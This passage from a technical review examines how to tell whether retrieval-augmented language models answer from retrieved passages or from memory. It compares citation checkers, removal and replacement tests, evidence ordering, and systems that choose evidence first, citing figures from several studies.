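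In about a quarter of the cases, the largest Qwen model gave the number in the edited passage, added the one it had learned in training, and flagged the passage as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passage. These responses are probably the most useful for a reader because they show both sources.

### Why checking the cited passage is not enough

Developers usually check citations with a second model that judges whether the passage supports the statement. In this experiment, such a checker did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passage. Abbas and colleagues attribute this failure to the method itself, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

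That explanation fits ordinary use better than it fits the experiment. The edit removed the remembered number from the passages, and for Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained it, so an accurate checker would have caught them all. But the checker rated these answers as better supported, on average, than the answers that followed the passage, so the failure was at least partly the checker's. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory mostly agree, and when they do, even a perfect checker can't tell which one the model used.

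The best method tested compares the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. On this measure, a randomly chosen answer from memory scored higher than a randomly chosen answer from the passages 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting one passage at a time, which resembles the older removal test FARM, reached 61% on the same comparison.

Even 79% is too low for practical warnings. Let $p$ be the share of warnings that are right, and let $c$ be the cost of missing a memory answer, relative to the cost of a false alarm. An average warning then saves $pc$ and costs $1 - p$, so it is worth giving only if

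$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c}$$

If a false warning is as bad as a missed memory answer, warnings help only when more than half of them are right, and the best rate was 45%. If a missed memory answer is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%. With that weighting, warnings reduce the weighted total of mistakes by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most about 7% for the other models.

### Two tests that can disagree

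In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) remove information instead of replacing it. They record the model's answer with the information, then have the model answer four times without it. If the first answer agrees with the information, they call the information influential when at most one of the four later answers also agrees with it, and not influential when at least three do.

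The removal test and the replacement test can give opposite results. For 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages. In 191 of these cases, it still followed the passage when the passage gave a false number. The passage would mostly not count as influential under the removal test, since the model could give the same answer without it, but under the replacement test the answer came from the passage.

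Removing the passage shows whether the model needed it, and replacing it shows whether the passage could override the model's memory. When the passage and the model's memory give the same number, neither test shows which one the model used for that answer. Khan and Bhuyan's planting test doesn't show this either, because it changes only what else the model could cite.

Zhou and colleagues used removal to test whether models can identify what influenced their answers. Eleven leading models answered questions that came with a suggestion from the user, and had to list any information their answers relied on. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.66. Nine models listed an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also listed 23% of the suggestions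 that made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on the models' own responses, correcting only the final statement of what the answer relied on. For user suggestions, the balanced accuracy of these statements rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Accuracy also improved for retrieved passages, which the training covered too. Training a model to mention the influence in its written reasoning produced a score of 0.74 for the reasoning, but only 0.50 for the final answer that a user would read.

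### The order of the evidence

An answer can also depend on how the evidence is arranged. In *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same questions with different arrangements of the text. One HotpotQA question asks for the lead character of the sitcom *Get Smart*. The model that read the paragraphs in their original order answered "Agent 99", another character. When the paragraphs containing the supporting facts came first, the answer was Maxwell Smart.

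Putting the gold paragraphs first raised answer F1 from 78.0 to 80.6 on HotpotQA, from 78.2 to 82.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 58.1 to 65.1 on MuSiQue. Two systems can therefore receive the same evidence and still answer differently. A developer can't use this ordering directly because it requires knowing which paragraphs are gold, but a ranking model trained on gold-paragraph labels recovered part of the benefit.

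Their other experiments suggest that these models relied heavily on the text. Removing the gold evidence lowered F1 on HotpotQA by 53.5 points, while removing other paragraphs changed F1 by at most 6.3 points on any dataset. When a search kept only five paragraphs, the models answered at least as well as with the full text if those paragraphs included all the gold evidence. If any of it was missing, F1 fell by 22 to 41 points. These questions usually require combining two or more facts, and the models evidently could not answer them well from memory.

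### Systems that choose the evidence first

Several newer systems choose the evidence before they write the answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into three steps. A model marks relevant passages in the documents, groups them into a plan with one group for each sentence of the answer, and then writes the sentences one at a time. Each sentence cites the passages in its group.

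For long answers to questions, human judges found 94.4% of sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for a model that cites whole documents as it writes. Checking took them 35 seconds instead of 59 because the citations were much shorter. On summaries of several documents, support was lower, at 79.9% against 89.3%.

But the model still sees the text around the marked passages while it writes, and this affected what it wrote. Of 109 sentences that the judges found unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the details missing from the marked passage were often right next to it. Those details fit Schuff and colleagues' definition of silent facts.

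*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) splits a question into simpler ones. For each one, a model reads eight passages, copies one sentence as evidence and gives a short answer. Between 95% and 99% of the copied sentences appear word for word in the passage they cite, so a reader can check them easily. But the model that gives the final answer reads five whole passages along with notes of the earlier answers.

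Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, begin with a draft based on all the passages and remove statements that a checker finds unsupported. The model then answers the question again from each useful passage separately, so a statement in one of these answers can come only from that passage or from memory. The last step lifts this restriction, because the model sees all the original passages again when it merges the results into one answer. Qian and colleagues include the passages to resolve ambiguous references, the same problem that made selected sentences hard to use on their own in HotpotQA.

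| System | What the model reads when it writes the final answer | Restricts the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Marked passages and the text around them | No |
| Gu | Five whole passages and notes | No |
| Qian and colleagues | Checked statements and all the passages | Only in the middle step |
| Nahid and Rafiei (PRISM) | The selected evidence | Yes, apart from memory |

GRACE, which rewards a model for quoting evidence before it answers, likewise only orders the output.

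Gu also tested the final model with only the notes or only the passages. With only the notes, F1 fell by 4.9 points on MuSiQue, 2.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.4 on HotpotQA. With only the passages, it fell by 4.6 points on MuSiQue but rose by 1.9 on HotpotQA, so the notes made the final HotpotQA answers slightly worse. The drop with notes alone probably overstates how much F1 a strict design would lose, because the notes contain the simpler questions and their answers but not the copied sentences. A model that read only those sentences would be closer to Select and Forget, but Gu did not include one in the comparison.
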